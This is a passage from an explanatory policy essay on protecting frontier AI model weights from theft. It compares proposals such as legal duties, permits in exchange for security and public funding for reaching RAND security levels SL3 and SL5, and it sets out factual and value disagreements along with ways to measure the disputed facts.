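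Competition makes this worse because a thief can choose the easiest target. If five developers have similar models and four of them reach SL5, a state can still steal a comparable model from the fifth, despite what the other four spent on security. Developers have some self-interested reason to invest, since a lead gained by neglecting security may pass to whoever steals the model. That reason is weaker if the developer expects never to find out about the theft.

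| Proposal | Who pays | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared voluntary standards | Developers | Everyone knows what good protection involves, and customers can ask for it | A developer can still save money by ignoring them |
| A legal duty for all large developers | Developers, and customers through prices | Careful companies no longer lose ground to careless ones at home | Foreign competitors may be exempt, and detailed rules age quickly |
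| Faster power and permits in return for security | Developers pay for the security, and the government gives priority | Security enters the design before construction | It reaches only new sites |
| Government-funded research and facilities | Taxpayers | Projects that no company could justify can go ahead | Rich companies get a subsidy, and the state gains control |
| Deterrence and shared intelligence | Taxpayers | States face consequences, and companies get better warnings | It depends on detecting the theft and naming the thief |

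*Compute in America* proposes that the government give developers permits in exchange for adequate security. This is attractive because developers badly want electricity and the government wouldn't need to give them money. It would still need a good standard for what counts as "adequate security".

A legal duty seems the best way to get every large developer to SL3. RAND considers that level feasible within a year, and much of the security protects the company's own property, so there is little reason for taxpayers to fund it. Public money is easier to justify for SL5, where most of the benefit goes to the public, provided that companies pay to use the facilities and independent inspectors can enter them. Nevo leaves open whether governments should eventually require SL5, reward it or rely on companies to adopt it voluntarily. Governments can decide that later, but the research and construction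 need to start now if SL5 is to be an option by 2029.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could narrow several of these disputes:

| Disputed fact | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| How long a stolen model stays ahead | Developers disclose test scores for old internal models, and researchers compare them with open-weight models on private tests |
| Whether strong protection can stop a state | Government teams attack the systems every quarter, as Nevo proposes, and count how often they reach a decoy model |
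| How much isolation slows research | Teams run similar projects inside and outside an enclave and compare the time taken |
| How much distillation helps a rival | Researchers train matching models with and without another model's answers |
| Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers | After each release, researchers track how fast defenders fix flaws and how fast attackers exploit them |

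None of these measurements would be perfect. Government attack teams, for example, might hold back their best methods to keep them secret, which would make the defences look stronger than they are. But even rough results would be better than the expert guesses both sides now rely on.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Two people may agree that SL5 would delay useful research by a year and cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, yet disagree about whether the reduced risk justifies the delay. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may not consider the delay a drawback.

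People also differ over whom they trust with a powerful model. Some may prefer a few well-guarded companies, others a government, and others the widest possible access, even if it leads to more misuse. National loyalty also affects their views. Nevo writes about protecting American systems from America's adversaries, but a reader in another country may want to keep the weights from terrorists without wanting the United States to keep its lead.
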